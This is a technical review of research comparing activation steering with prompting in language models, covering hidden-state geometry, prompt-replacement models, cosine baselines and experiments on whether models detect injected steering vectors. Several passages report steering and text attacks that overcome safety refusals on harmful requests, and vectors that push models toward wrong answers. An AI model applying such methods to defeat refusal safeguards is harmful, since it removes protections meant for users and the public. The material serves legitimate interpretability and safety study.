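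With 32 or 64 demonstrations, Llama often stopped refusing. But its hidden states were closest to the steered ones when there were no demonstrations, and they moved farther away as the number of demonstrations rose. In Qwen, Gemma and a 4-bit version of Llama, the distances also grew, but only slightly.

Mishra and colleagues' inference that demonstrations and steering overcome refusal by different internal means doesn't follow from the distances. Suppose steering moves a hidden state by 5 along some direction, while a prefix moves it by 3 along the same direction and by 10 at right angles to it. The unsteered state is 5 away from the steered one without the prefix, and √(2² + 10²), or about 10.2, away with it. The prefix roughly doubles the distance, even though it produces 60% of steering's movement along the shared direction.

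A prefix of 64 demonstrations changes the model's willingness to answer, but it also changes the topics in the context, the format and the position of every later token. Any shift more than twice as long as the steering shift will increase the distance to the steered state, whatever its direction. To find out whether the demonstrations and the vector share a direction, one would have to measure movement along the vector separately from the rest.

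The measure of success is also weak. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as compliant if it contained no phrase from a list of common refusals. In one of their sample replies with 64 demonstrations, Llama proposed a harmless program instead of the one requested. This method would probably count that reply as a success, so some of the apparent compliance may be confusion.

They also tried other ways to find a matching prompt, which they call preliminary. An automatic prompt optimiser didn't find one. When they told Llama to copy the steered reply, it did so word for word, but its hidden states still differed from the steered ones. This isn't surprising, since copying a text is a different task from composing it. They also trained a prefix of up to 15 "soft tokens", lists of numbers that needn't correspond to any real token. The theorem doesn't cover soft tokens, but even these failed to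 reproduce the steered replies. The searches may therefore have been too weak to find a match even if one existed.

Mishra and colleagues have better evidence for their practical warning that a successful steering attack doesn't guarantee that a prompt would succeed. They compared steering with a simple text attack on 572 harmful requests. In six ordinary models, the text attack succeeded on 77% to almost 100% of requests, and steering on 98% to 100%. A seventh model had extra safety training during which its hidden states were disturbed. The text attack never worked on it, while steering worked 91% of the time. A different text attack might have succeeded. The results for the other six models show that a prompt can often produce the same kind of behaviour as steering without producing the same hidden states.

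### Exact and approximate matches

The theorem applies even to a steering coefficient of one billionth. A vector that small would almost certainly leave the model's reply unchanged, yet the resulting hidden state would almost surely differ from every state a prompt can produce. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that adding a full stop to an instruction also changes the hidden state, but few people would conclude from this that the model handles the two instructions by different mechanisms.

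The more useful question is how close a prompt can come to a steered state, and whether the remaining difference affects what later layers do. Mishra and colleagues leave this for future work. Llama-3.2-1B's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, so placing a prompted state within half a ball's radius of every point in the ball would take at least 2²⁰⁴⁸, or about 10⁶¹⁶, prompts. There are far fewer 20-token prompts than that, but there are more 121-token prompts. The number of prompts alone doesn't settle the question, because whether any of them comes close to a particular steered state depends on which hidden states the model produces from them.

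Some evidence suggests that leaving the region of natural states can change a model's outputs. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and fits a curved surface, or manifold, to the model's hidden states. Steering in a straight line produced outputs far from those the model gives without steering, while steering along the surface produced more natural ones. But the days of the week form a cycle, so a straight path between two of them may well cut across the curve. It isn't clear that the same is true of a trait like sarcasm.

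Hidden states can also differ without any visible effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that large families of different steering vectors have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. A prompt might therefore produce a hidden state some distance from the steered one and still have the same effect.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) shows that steering can exactly match the effect of an extra prompt token at another point in the computation, the output of an attention head. The extra token adds one more value to the weighted average that the head computes. Instead of adding this token, Zhu and Zhu add a vector to the hidden state of an existing one. They choose the vector so that the existing token receives the combined attention weight of both tokens and its value becomes the weighted average of their two values. The head's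 output is then exactly what it would have been with the extra token. This works if some direction in the hidden state affects the token's key, and hence its attention weight, but not its value.

A vector built for one particular query also works for many others. If queries have 128 dimensions, the query can change freely in 126 or 127 of them without breaking the match. For other queries, the error is at most proportional to their distance from the set of matching queries. Matching a longer prompt imposes more constraints, and in tests on OLMo 3 7B, errors tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens.

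This is compatible with Mishra and colleagues' theorem, because the hidden states still differ. Zhu and Zhu also consider a single layer with the rest of the context held fixed, and don't claim that steering can match a prompt throughout the model. Within those limits, a later token can get the same information from a steered token as from a prompt.

### Whether a model can detect steering

If steered states are unlike any that text produces, a model might be able to detect them. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report whether they detected an injected thought and what it was about. They made each concept's vector by subtracting the average hidden state for 152 everyday words from the hidden state for the prompt "Tell me about {concept}". They added the vector at the last token of a prompt, about two-thirds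 of the way through the layers.

After training on 500 concepts, the seven models were tested on 121 new ones. Detection rates ranged from 43.3% for Llama 3 8B to 95.5% for Qwen 2.5 32B, which also named the concept in 71.2% of cases. Before training, the rates were between 0% and 8.1%. None of the trained models reported an injection when there was none.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa didn't compare the injections with prompts about the same concept. In their text controls, they injected one concept while the prompt mentioned another. They therefore didn't test whether the trained model would report an injected thought about violins if a user had been writing about violins without any injection. If it did, it would be detecting the concept, which a prompt can also put into its hidden states, rather than detecting steering.

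*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. The researchers gave three models, none trained for detection, a prompt with ten labelled tokens and added a concept vector to one token or none. The models had to name the affected token or answer "none". When a vector was added, they named the right token 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. This accuracy stayed low when the concept's name was put into the text instead, so the models didn't treat the word and the vector alike. But a single word in a list is a much weaker prompt than an instruction to think or write about the concept, and such an instruction might still produce a response similar to the one the vector produces.

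A model's ability to report an injection also depends on its training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections at one strength, with no false alarms. Removing the model's refusal direction raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. Before post-training (the training that turns it into an assistant), the model reported injections about equally often whether or not there was one. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the experimenters stopped steering before asking about it, so the model could rely only on what remained in the hidden states of earlier tokens. It still identified the injection in 39.9% of cases, with 0.8% false alarms, when the prompt explained how this might be possible.

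An injected vector can make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything, which may explain some reports of detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) checks for this by injecting vectors while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Because of the results, the paper switches to tests that a general bias towards "yes" can't affect. Zou and colleagues' task also avoids the problem, since the model has to choose among ten positions.

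Even if a model can detect steering, that doesn't show that it recognises states no prompt can reach. Mishra and colleagues' theorem also covers random vectors, so adding one gives a state that almost surely matches no prompt. Yet in Zou and colleagues' experiment, the models located random vectors of the same length less often than chance. One of Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models, Gemma 2 9B, was trained to dismiss random vectors and did so 94% of the time. It had learned to recognise certain directions, since it detected 64% to 96% of vectors whose cosine with the kind used in training was about 0.7 or higher, but at most 9% of those with a cosine below 0.3.

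Detection didn't protect the models from steering either. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used vectors to steer five of them towards particular wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave those answers more often after detection training than before it, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

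## The view that prompting is steering applied unevenly across tokens

Mishra and colleagues' theorem rules out an exact match between prompted and steered states, but it doesn't describe how they differ. In a May 2026 paper presented at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, Heyman and Vandeputte propose that prompting amounts to steering whose strength varies from token to token. They regard this as complementary to the account by Bigelow and colleagues, in which demonstrations add evidence for a concept and steering changes its prior probability.

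### When prompting would be constant steering

Heyman and Vandeputte state two assumptions under which a prompt would do the same as constant steering at a given layer. Let sᵢ be the prompt-induced shift at token i of the reply:

- One direction: sᵢ = cᵢz for every token, where z is a fixed vector and cᵢ is a number.
- Equal size: |sᵢ| = |sⱼ| for every pair of tokens.

If both hold, the prompt adds the same vector at every token (strictly, its sign could still flip).

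They tested the equal-size assumption on replies that Llama-3.2-3B wrote under instructions to be sycophantic. The assumption was false, since the length of the shift at layer 16 varied greatly from token to token. They saw the same variation in other models and for other traits.

The measurement doesn't test the one-direction assumption, because the length of a shift doesn't indicate its direction. Heyman and Vandeputte adopt the assumption as a plausible approximation because earlier studies had found directions that control behaviour. The test is how well a model built on this assumption can imitate a prompt.

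Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, reach a similar view of constant steering mathematically. They start from an earlier proof by Dherin and colleagues. If removing an instruction from the prompt changes the attention output at token i by δᵢ, then adding δᵢ and making a matching change to the MLP's weights exactly reproduces the instruction's effect on that layer. Both corrections differ from token to token. If a single vector v is used at every token, the total squared error Σ|δᵢ − v|² is smallest when v is the mean of the δᵢ.

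This justifies the common practice of averaging, but the best constant vector can still imitate a prompt poorly. Suppose an instruction shifts four tokens by 0, 0, 0 and 8 along one direction. The mean shift is 2. The total squared error is 8² = 64 without steering, and 2² + 2² + 2² + 6² = 48 when the mean is added to every token. The best constant vector removes only a quarter of the error, even though all the shifts lie along one direction.

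Mazzawi and colleagues also tried fixed corrections in Gemma 3 1B, combining the mean vector with a fixed change to the weights at each layer. Without the instruction, the altered model added and multiplied lists of numbers as accurately as the original model did with the instruction. It translated French words into English correctly 92.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the prompted model, but named countries' capitals correctly only 47.6% of the time, compared with 79.0%. The model multiplies the changed weights by each token's hidden state, so their effect still varies from token to token, and these results don't show what a constant vector can do alone.

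### Which tokens a prompt shifts most

In the sycophantic replies that Heyman and Vandeputte examined, the prompt had its strongest effects at sentence boundaries and at branching points, where the reply could become more or less sycophantic. A branching point might be the word after "I", where the model could write either "agree" or "doubt". The prompt has little left to influence in the middle of a fixed phrase.

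The tokens with the largest shifts were fairly consistent across layers, but some layers contributed more than others. Heyman and Vandeputte used the local version of the shift to isolate each layer's contribution. They found that layers that added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question alternated with layers that acted on many tokens.

In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that experimenters had chosen for single-layer steering was the last one that contributed heavily to the prompt's effect, or the one right after it. They had mostly chosen those layers because steering worked best there. Steering thus seems to work best at about the point where the model has finished adding most of the prompt's effect. The reason may be that later layers use the shifts from prompts and steering vectors in similar ways, though the match between layers is only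 indirect evidence for that.

### A steering coefficient computed from the hidden state

Heyman and Vandeputte replace the equal-size assumption with the weaker assumption that the size of the shift at a token depends only on the token's hidden state before steering. They reason that an instruction's effect on a token depends on how well the instruction's keys match the token's query, which the attention head computes from the token's hidden state. For a fixed instruction, the hidden state should therefore largely determine the size of the shift.

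Their formula is

h′ = h + α · ReLU(h·w + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, w is a second vector, b is a number and α is an overall coefficient. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The vector w is similar to an instruction's key, because h·w is large when the hidden state h matches w. If b is −2, α is 1 and z has length 1, tokens with h·w equal to 1, 3 and 12 move by 0, 1 and 10.

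Heyman and Vandeputte call this a Prompt Steering Replacement model. One version steers at a single layer, and the other steers at every layer, with a separate w, b and z for each. In the second version, the steering at each layer acts on hidden states that earlier layers have already steered.

To train the replacement for a trait, they paired each of five instructions to show the trait with each of 20 questions and sampled ten replies per pair, 1,000 in all. They discarded replies that were incoherent or didn't show the trait. They then ran each remaining reply through the model twice, once with the instruction and once with the replacement instead, and adjusted w, b and z to reduce the squared difference between the two sets of hidden states. The single-layer version minimises this difference at the steered layer and all later ones.

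During training, α is a judge's score for how strongly the reply showed the trait. α therefore sets how strongly to steer, while w and b determine where. Because the replacement learns only from replies in which the prompt worked, it could in principle produce the trait more reliably than the prompt does.

They trained other versions to make the saved reply as probable as possible, which doesn't require reproducing the prompted hidden states.

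### Trait scores

Heyman and Vandeputte tested the replacement on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), with 20 new questions per trait. One judge scored each reply for the trait and another for coherence. Stronger steering usually raises the trait score but makes replies less coherent, so they adjusted α until the steered replies were as coherent on average as the prompted ones. The table gives the average trait scores at that point. "Trained" means trained to reproduce the prompted hidden states.

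| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| One layer, constant, difference in means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, constant, trained | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, token-specific, trained | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, constant, trained | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, token-specific, trained | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

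The all-layer token-specific model beats prompting in all three language models and scores far above the usual difference in means. But it differs from the difference in means in three ways at once: Heyman and Vandeputte trained its vectors to imitate a prompt, let the steering strength vary between tokens, and applied it at every layer.

At a single layer, training the vector adds 14 to 29 points, and letting its strength vary between tokens adds another 9 to 25. At all layers, varying the strength makes almost no difference. The constant version averages 90.2 across the three models and the token-specific version 90.9, and the constant version scores higher in Llama-3.2-3B. The constant version is more prone to oversteering, where a higher α lowers both the trait score and coherence. Still, steering at every layer with constant strength can match a prompt's trait scores.

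"Equal coherence" is harder to interpret for hallucination, because the coherence judge is instructed to give a score of 100 only to answers without hallucinations. A prompt or vector that succeeds in making the model hallucinate may therefore lose coherence points.

Heyman and Vandeputte also used AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work one of 500 concepts into its answers to unrelated requests. On a scale from 0 to 2, the all-layer token-specific model scored 0.871 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. Its answers expressed the concepts more strongly than prompted answers did but were less relevant to the requests, with a relevance score of 1.427 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 1.760 for prompting.

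*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the replacement models among 23 methods and measured a wider range of side effects, including losses in knowledge, mathematics and safety. In the same two Gemma models, any form of activation steering that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects overall. On 50 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, the all-layer replacement raised concept expression by 1.31 points and lowered relevance by 0.48, while prompting raised expression by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11.

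Some of the extra side effects may come from the replacement's strength alone, rather than from a failure to imitate a prompt. Yang and colleagues ran it at α = 2, the setting with the best overall score, while Heyman and Vandeputte's training never uses an α above 1. The comparison is therefore between a prompt and an imitation at least twice as strong as any used in training.

### How closely the hidden states match

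A replacement could have a high trait score and still produce quite different hidden states from a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore measured the relative error,

relative error = |s − d| / |s|

where s is the shift caused by the prompt and d is the shift caused by steering, for the same token and layer. A perfect imitation has a relative error of 0. Without steering, d is zero and the relative error is 1, so a value of 1 means that the steered state is no closer to the prompted one than an unsteered state is. Above 1, steering has moved the hidden state further from the prompted one.

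An average relative error above 1 does not show that a constant vector points the wrong way, because a vector with exactly the right direction can easily have an error that large. Suppose a prompt shifts one token by 10 and another by 1 along the same line. A constant vector of length 5.5 matches the average shift, but its relative error is 4.5/10 = 0.45 at the first token and 4.5/1 = 4.5 at the second, for an average of about 2.5.

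For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, constant steering at layer 16 had a relative error above 1 at that layer, so by this measure it imitated the prompt worse than no steering did. The error fell below 1 in later layers, and other models and traits had similar error curves. Heyman and Vandeputte also examined two replies token by token and found that the effect of constant steering had begun to resemble the prompt's uneven pattern by layer 26.

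They take this to mean that the model partly recovers from an unnatural state. Attention may help explain how. Attention heads in later layers can read the added vector from earlier tokens, and how strongly they do so at each token depends on that token's query, as with a prompt. A vector added evenly across tokens could therefore have an uneven effect.

Constant steering at all layers also had a low relative error, so the model can produce much of the unevenness itself. Prompting and constant steering therefore differ most at the layer where the experimenter adds the vector, and less in the layers that follow.

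The all-layer token-specific model came closest to the prompt. From layer 10 onwards, its hidden states were closer to the prompted ones than those from a different prompt for the same trait were. Heyman and Vandeputte made this comparison using the five instructions from the training set.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the replacement was trained on all five instructions and so should learn something like their average effect. An average is closer to each of its members than the members are to one another. If each instruction causes a common shift plus its own shift of length 1, and these individual shifts are at right angles, then the effects of any two instructions differ by √2 (about 1.41), but each differs from the average of the five by only √0.8 (about 0.89). Simply averaging the five prompts' effects would also have passed the test.

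The replacement still had to reproduce the common part at each token on held-out questions, using only one direction per layer. One direction per layer seems to be a good approximation, at least for sycophancy. Comparing the replacement with a sixth instruction that wasn't used in training would better show how far this extends.

A replacement can also closely match the prompted hidden states without adding what the prompt adds at each layer. The all-layer constant and token-specific models reached similar hidden states even though their vectors had low cosine similarity. To study what a prompt does at one layer, Heyman and Vandeputte recommend replacing only that layer's contribution in an otherwise prompted run.

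### Formatting instructions

The one-direction assumption worked much less well for formatting. Heyman and Vandeputte tested twelve types of formatting instruction, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) or avoiding commas, on four language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. When steered with the all-layer token-specific model, which was trained to reproduce prompted states, the language models followed 49% to 71% of the instructions, compared with 62% to 86% when prompted. For several types, training barely reduced the difference between the steered and prompted hidden states, so one direction per layer evidently couldn't reproduce the prompt's effect.

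Part of the shortfall comes from the test, because five of the twelve types need a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single trained vector can't supply. With those five types excluded, the gap to prompting shrank by more than half in every model but didn't disappear. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the replacement scored 78.7% and prompting 85.4%.

A formatting instruction may need several directions because it requires different outputs at different points. An answer in JSON, for example, needs an opening brace at the start, quotation marks around each name and a closing brace at the end. A coefficient that varies from token to token can change how strongly a single direction is applied, but not the direction itself.

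The same formula did better when Heyman and Vandeputte trained it only to make successful replies likely. On the seven instruction types that need no further detail, the all-layer steering model trained this way beat prompting in three of the four language models. The training goal made an even larger difference at a single layer. Phi-3-mini followed 29.3% of these instructions with the version trained to reproduce hidden states and 69.7% with the version trained on replies.

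Steering along one direction can thus often produce the right format even where it can't reproduce the prompt's hidden states. The model then probably reaches the same behaviour through a different internal process. These format results fit the account less well than the trait results do, where imitating the hidden states more closely also gave better scores.

Heyman and Vandeputte suggest using several directions per layer for such instructions. They also note that their work covers single instructions, not full system prompts, which often combine a role, a tone and several rules.

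### Steering only a few tokens

If a prompt barely affects most tokens, steering every token equally may be unnecessary. Zhu and Zhu tested this with prefix steering, which adds a vector only at the last token of the prompt and sometimes at the first few tokens of the reply.

This view came from the result that steering one token can have the same effect on an attention head as adding one prompt token. Suppose a later token gives an existing token a weight of 3 and an added prompt token a weight of 1, before the head scales the weights to add up to one. To replace both, the steered token needs a weight of 4 and a value that combines three quarters of its original value with one quarter of the prompt token's. Moving its hidden state a quarter of the way towards the prompt token's gives the right value. Then moving it in a direction that affects the key but not the value gives the right weight.

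A vector built this way depends on the prompt, the surrounding text and the later token's query. In their experiments, Zhu and Zhu therefore used ordinary difference-in-means vectors, which they can apply to any input.

The experiments covered two OLMo 3 and two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment, being polite, and giving the answer to a mathematics problem either in a box or in plain text. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token, and lowered accuracy less on tests of knowledge or mathematics. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers. Steering had a stronger effect than prompting on refusal and plain-text answers. For plain-text answers, this may be because the models tend to box mathematical answers anyway.

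A short intervention can make up for its length with greater strength. If an experimenter steers many tokens with coefficient λ, the coefficient that gives roughly the same attention output from one of them is

β = λ × (total attention weight on the steered tokens) / (attention weight on the chosen token)

If the chosen token receives a twentieth of the attention that goes to all the steered tokens, steering all of them with a coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to steering that token alone with a coefficient of 2. In OLMo 3 7B, the predicted β gave the smallest average difference among the values Zhu and Zhu tried.

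Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, found something similar with vectors trained for just four tokens, the first two and last two of the prompt. On AxBench, these vectors scored higher than vectors trained for every token in all three models tested. They also lowered arithmetic accuracy much less. Qwen2.5-32B solved 97.0% of a set of school mathematics problems without steering, 78.2% with four tokens steered and 6.6% with every token steered. With prompting instead of steering, it solved 93.4%. When the prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, the two smaller models expressed the concept less successfully with four tokens steered than with every token steered.

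These results show that steering every token is often unnecessary, but they don't show that a prompt works like prefix steering. Prefix steering acts only at the beginning of the reply, whereas every later token can attend to a prompt, and the largest shifts it causes occur at branching points throughout the reply.

Steering may also have an effect through the words of the reply. In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it then completed the refusal without further steering. A model that has just written "Sorry" is likely to refuse, regardless of its earlier hidden states. The prompt-induced shift excludes this kind of influence.

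The formatting results are harder to explain this way because the format appears only after a long stretch of reasoning, though the reasoning could contain hints about it. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the altered hidden states or the generated text carries the effect forward. One test would be to let the steered model write its first few words, then recompute all the hidden states without steering and see whether the rest of the reply changes.

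## What cosine similarities between the two can and cannot show

The relative error that Heyman and Vandeputte used depends on both direction and size. Cosine similarity is a more direct test of whether a prompt and a steering vector move hidden states in the same direction. But it depends heavily on which hidden states the experimenter compares, and a value such as 0.25 can look either impressive or negligible.

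### From hidden states to a cosine

For each layer, an experimenter computes the cosine similarity between the shift that the prompt causes in the hidden state after that layer and the layer's steering vector.

Without the subtraction that gives the prompt-induced shift, an experimenter would find high cosines between prompts that ask for quite different things. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (July 2026) compares the hidden states of two prompts that end in the same unfinished sentence, such as "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". One begins with an instruction and three demonstrations about dogs, so the model is about to write "dog". The other contains only the final question and the unfinished sentence. Averaged over the tasks, the cosine between the two states was 0.77 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.55 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.82 in Qwen2.5-7B. The states are similar mainly because the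 prompts end the same way.

The order of averaging matters too. Suppose that a prompt shifts the hidden state by a length of 1 on each of 100 questions, that every shift has a cosine of 0.25 with the steering vector, and that the remaining parts of the shifts are unrelated to one another. The average of the 100 cosines is 0.25. But if the experimenter averages the shifts first, the unrelated parts mostly cancel. The part along the steering vector still has a length of 0.25, while the rest shrinks from 0.97 to about 0.097, so the cosine between the average shift and the vector is

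0.25 / √(0.25² + 0.097²) ≈ 0.93

Both figures are correct. The lower one describes the prompt's effect on a typical question, and the higher one describes what its effects have in common.

### What to compare a cosine with

Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. Cosines between random vectors in that space have a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.25 between a steering vector and the shift a prompt causes is 16 standard deviations above chance. But at 0.25, the steering vector accounts for only 0.25², or about 6%, of the shift's squared length. It would account for half at a cosine of about 0.71.

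A prompt-induced shift and a steering vector can have a higher cosine than random vectors do without sharing anything specific to the trait, because real hidden states don't spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* estimates that the middle-layer states of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 prompts vary appreciably in only 59 dimensions. If prompt-induced shifts and steering vectors both lay in a 59-dimensional space, the cosines between unrelated ones would have a standard deviation of about 1/√59 = 0.13, so a cosine of 0.25 would be less than two standard deviations above zero. The true number of dimensions is probably higher than 59, since 200 prompts can't reveal more than 200.

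Steering vectors for other traits, extracted in the same way, are a better baseline. Suppose a prompt asking for sarcasm shifts the hidden states in a direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the sarcasm vector and 0.22 with the politeness vector. Most of the agreement then probably comes from a shift that any instruction about tone would produce.

The cosine between the shifts caused by two paraphrases of a prompt indicates how high a cosine one could expect between a prompt's shift and a steering vector. If "be sarcastic" and "answer with sarcasm" cause shifts with a cosine of only 0.4, a steering vector that has a cosine of 0.35 with either shift is almost as similar to it as the other prompt's shift is. Heyman and Vandeputte made a similar comparison for the relative error, and it would be just as useful for cosines.

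The steering vector may also be noisy. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that vectors extracted from different samples of 200 to 500 examples had cosines above 0.99 with one another. With 5 to 30 examples, the vectors varied so much that the noise hid real differences between extraction methods. A low cosine with a vector built from a dozen examples may therefore be due to noise in that vector.

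### Seven ways to extract the same vector

Braun and colleagues studied how much the wording of the extraction prompts affects a steering vector. They used 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, such as willingness to let others change one's goals. Every question has one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't.

The standard method appends one answer or the other to the question, records the hidden state at the answer token and takes the difference in means between the two answers. Braun and colleagues call this "prefilled". They also tried preceding the question with an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and with five demonstrations. Using at least one of these three components gives seven combinations. When they didn't prefill the answer, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

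Comparing the vector from instructions alone with the standard prefilled vector comes close to comparing prompting and steering directly. The first is the average difference between the effects of two opposite instructions, and the second involves no instruction.

The vectors came from layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-chat, with 250 questions used to extract them and 500 to test them. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, depending on which two prompt types were compared. The four prefilled types had cosines of 0.25 to 0.86 with one another, and the other three had cosines of 0.32 to 0.44 with one another. The lowest value, 0.07, must therefore come from a pair in which only one type was prefilled.

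Braun and colleagues suggest that the cosines are low because the model needs one representation at the last token of the prompt, where it is about to choose an answer, and another at the answer token, where it is preparing whatever comes next. If so, the low cosines partly reflect the choice of token, and they don't show that the model represents the behaviour differently in instructions and answers.

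The steering measurements used logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Averaged over the datasets, all seven types of vector raised the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour, relative to the other answer. No type was clearly better than the rest, and each moved the logits in the wrong direction on between 29% and 43% of the test questions.

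Braun (2025) extends this study in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and tests whether the seven types of vector succeed on the same datasets and questions. They mostly succeeded on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. The correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and the vectors from demonstrations alone correlated negatively with many of the others. Vectors with different directions were therefore not interchangeable, since they worked on the same behaviours but often on different questions.

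These results all come from one model, one layer and multiple-choice questions. Braun notes that the vectors extracted from prefilled prompts may have had an advantage, because the test questions had the same format as those prompts.

### Agreement between examples

Braun and colleagues used the same datasets to measure how well a single direction describes a behaviour. For each question, they took the difference between the two hidden states and computed its cosine with the dataset's steering vector. In datasets where these cosines were higher on average, steering had a larger effect overall and had the opposite of the intended effect on fewer questions.

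The thesis also compares the length of a single question's difference with that of the steering vector. The difference was typically about twice as long in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. These ratios can be converted into cosines because the steering vector is the mean of the differences, so its length equals their average projection onto it. If the differences are on average twice as long as the vector, their average cosine with it, weighted by length, is 1/2, and if they are four times as long, it is 1/4. So even for behaviours that respond well to steering, most of the squared length of a typical difference comes from its component perpendicular to the steering vector.

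Adding an instruction to the extraction prompts made the hidden-state differences between paired prompts more similar in direction. With instructions and no prefilled answer, a vector from ten pairs of prompts had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector in most datasets. But these vectors steered no better than the others. The differences were probably more similar because every pair contained the same two instructions, so they all included the effect of the instructions' wording, whether or not that effect influences the behaviour.

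Two other studies looked for similar links and found none. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares pairs of test samples for the same concept. Samples with similar difference vectors did not need similar steering strengths before the concept appeared (correlation −0.034). In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the distance between positive and negative examples explained only 0.2% of the variation in steering success across 50 behaviours. Neither result contradicts Braun and colleagues, who compared whole datasets and measured agreement in direction. The first study compared samples within a single concept, and the second measured distance.

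### Before and after the answer

If token position matters as much as Braun and colleagues suspect, changing it should also change how well a vector steers. *Where Steering Signals Come From* tests this in the three models mentioned above, on target behaviors that include mentioning a given thing, adopting a persona or style, refusing, and writing nonsense. It varies the source text and the tokens whose hidden states go into the vector. The table gives the average success rate over the three models, using the best layers and steering strength found for each condition.

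| Source text | Last token | Mean over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer alone | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Vectors extracted from the answers alone did worst, even though the answers contained the target behaviour. The best vectors came from the last token of the prompt, when the model had processed the instruction but not yet started generating the answer. The paper concludes that a useful steering vector captures what the model is about to do rather than what it has already written.

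The evidence comes from 16 tasks, such as giving antonyms. Hidden states recorded just before the model answers "small" to "big" gave much better vectors than hidden states from a text that already contained "small". However, that text had neither an instruction nor demonstrations, and the experimenters averaged its hidden states over all tokens instead of using only the last token's. These differences may explain some of the gap.

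The best method took the hidden state for the unfinished sentence after the instruction and demonstrations, and subtracted the state for the same sentence alone. This difference is the shift induced by the prompt. Steering with the average of these differences succeeded 86.3% of the time in Gemma, 54.6% in Llama and 72.5% in Qwen. An ordinary difference in means, which subtracts the states of contrasting prompts, succeeded 60.1%, 34.8% and 58.4% of the time, respectively.

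The average direction in which a prompt moves hidden states, measured just before the behaviour begins, is a good steering vector. This gives some support to the shared-direction view, but it doesn't show that a vector from another source works by moving hidden states in that direction. It also means that a persona vector averaged over replies may have a low cosine with a prompt's shift because the two are measured at different points in the computation.

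The formula for turning hidden states into a vector can matter much less than the choice of states. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared the difference in means with the direction found by a logistic regression classifier on the same hidden states. The two directions were closely aligned at all layers for both traits they studied.

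### Vectors from different layers

Two steering vectors can serve the same purpose at different layers and still point in different directions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 between most vectors extracted from Gemma-3 12B with the same type of cue but different question sets. The exception was a vector from layer 3, which aligned with none of the others. But vectors for three different cues had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, even though they came from layers as far apart as 12 and 41.

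*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) uses steering vectors trained to improve reasoning, and tracks how adding one at a single layer shifts the hidden states at all later layers. The shift was still nearly uniform at the next layer, but it soon became almost orthogonal to the vectors trained for the later layers. If a vector is added at layer 10, a fair comparison with a prompt at layer 20 should therefore use the shift that steering has produced by layer 20, not the added vector.

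Heyman and Vandeputte's replacement models for prompts are more puzzling, because their vectors point in different directions even at the same layer. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the constant and token-specific models that steer at every layer had vectors with low cosine similarity to each other, although both models kept the hidden states close to the prompted ones from the early middle layers onwards. The vectors trained for a single layer were nearly orthogonal to the all-layer vectors at that layer, but resembled one another more.

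The single-layer result arises because a single-layer vector has to reproduce everything the prompt has done up to that layer. An all-layer vector adds only that layer's share at each layer, so it should not closely resemble the accumulated shift.

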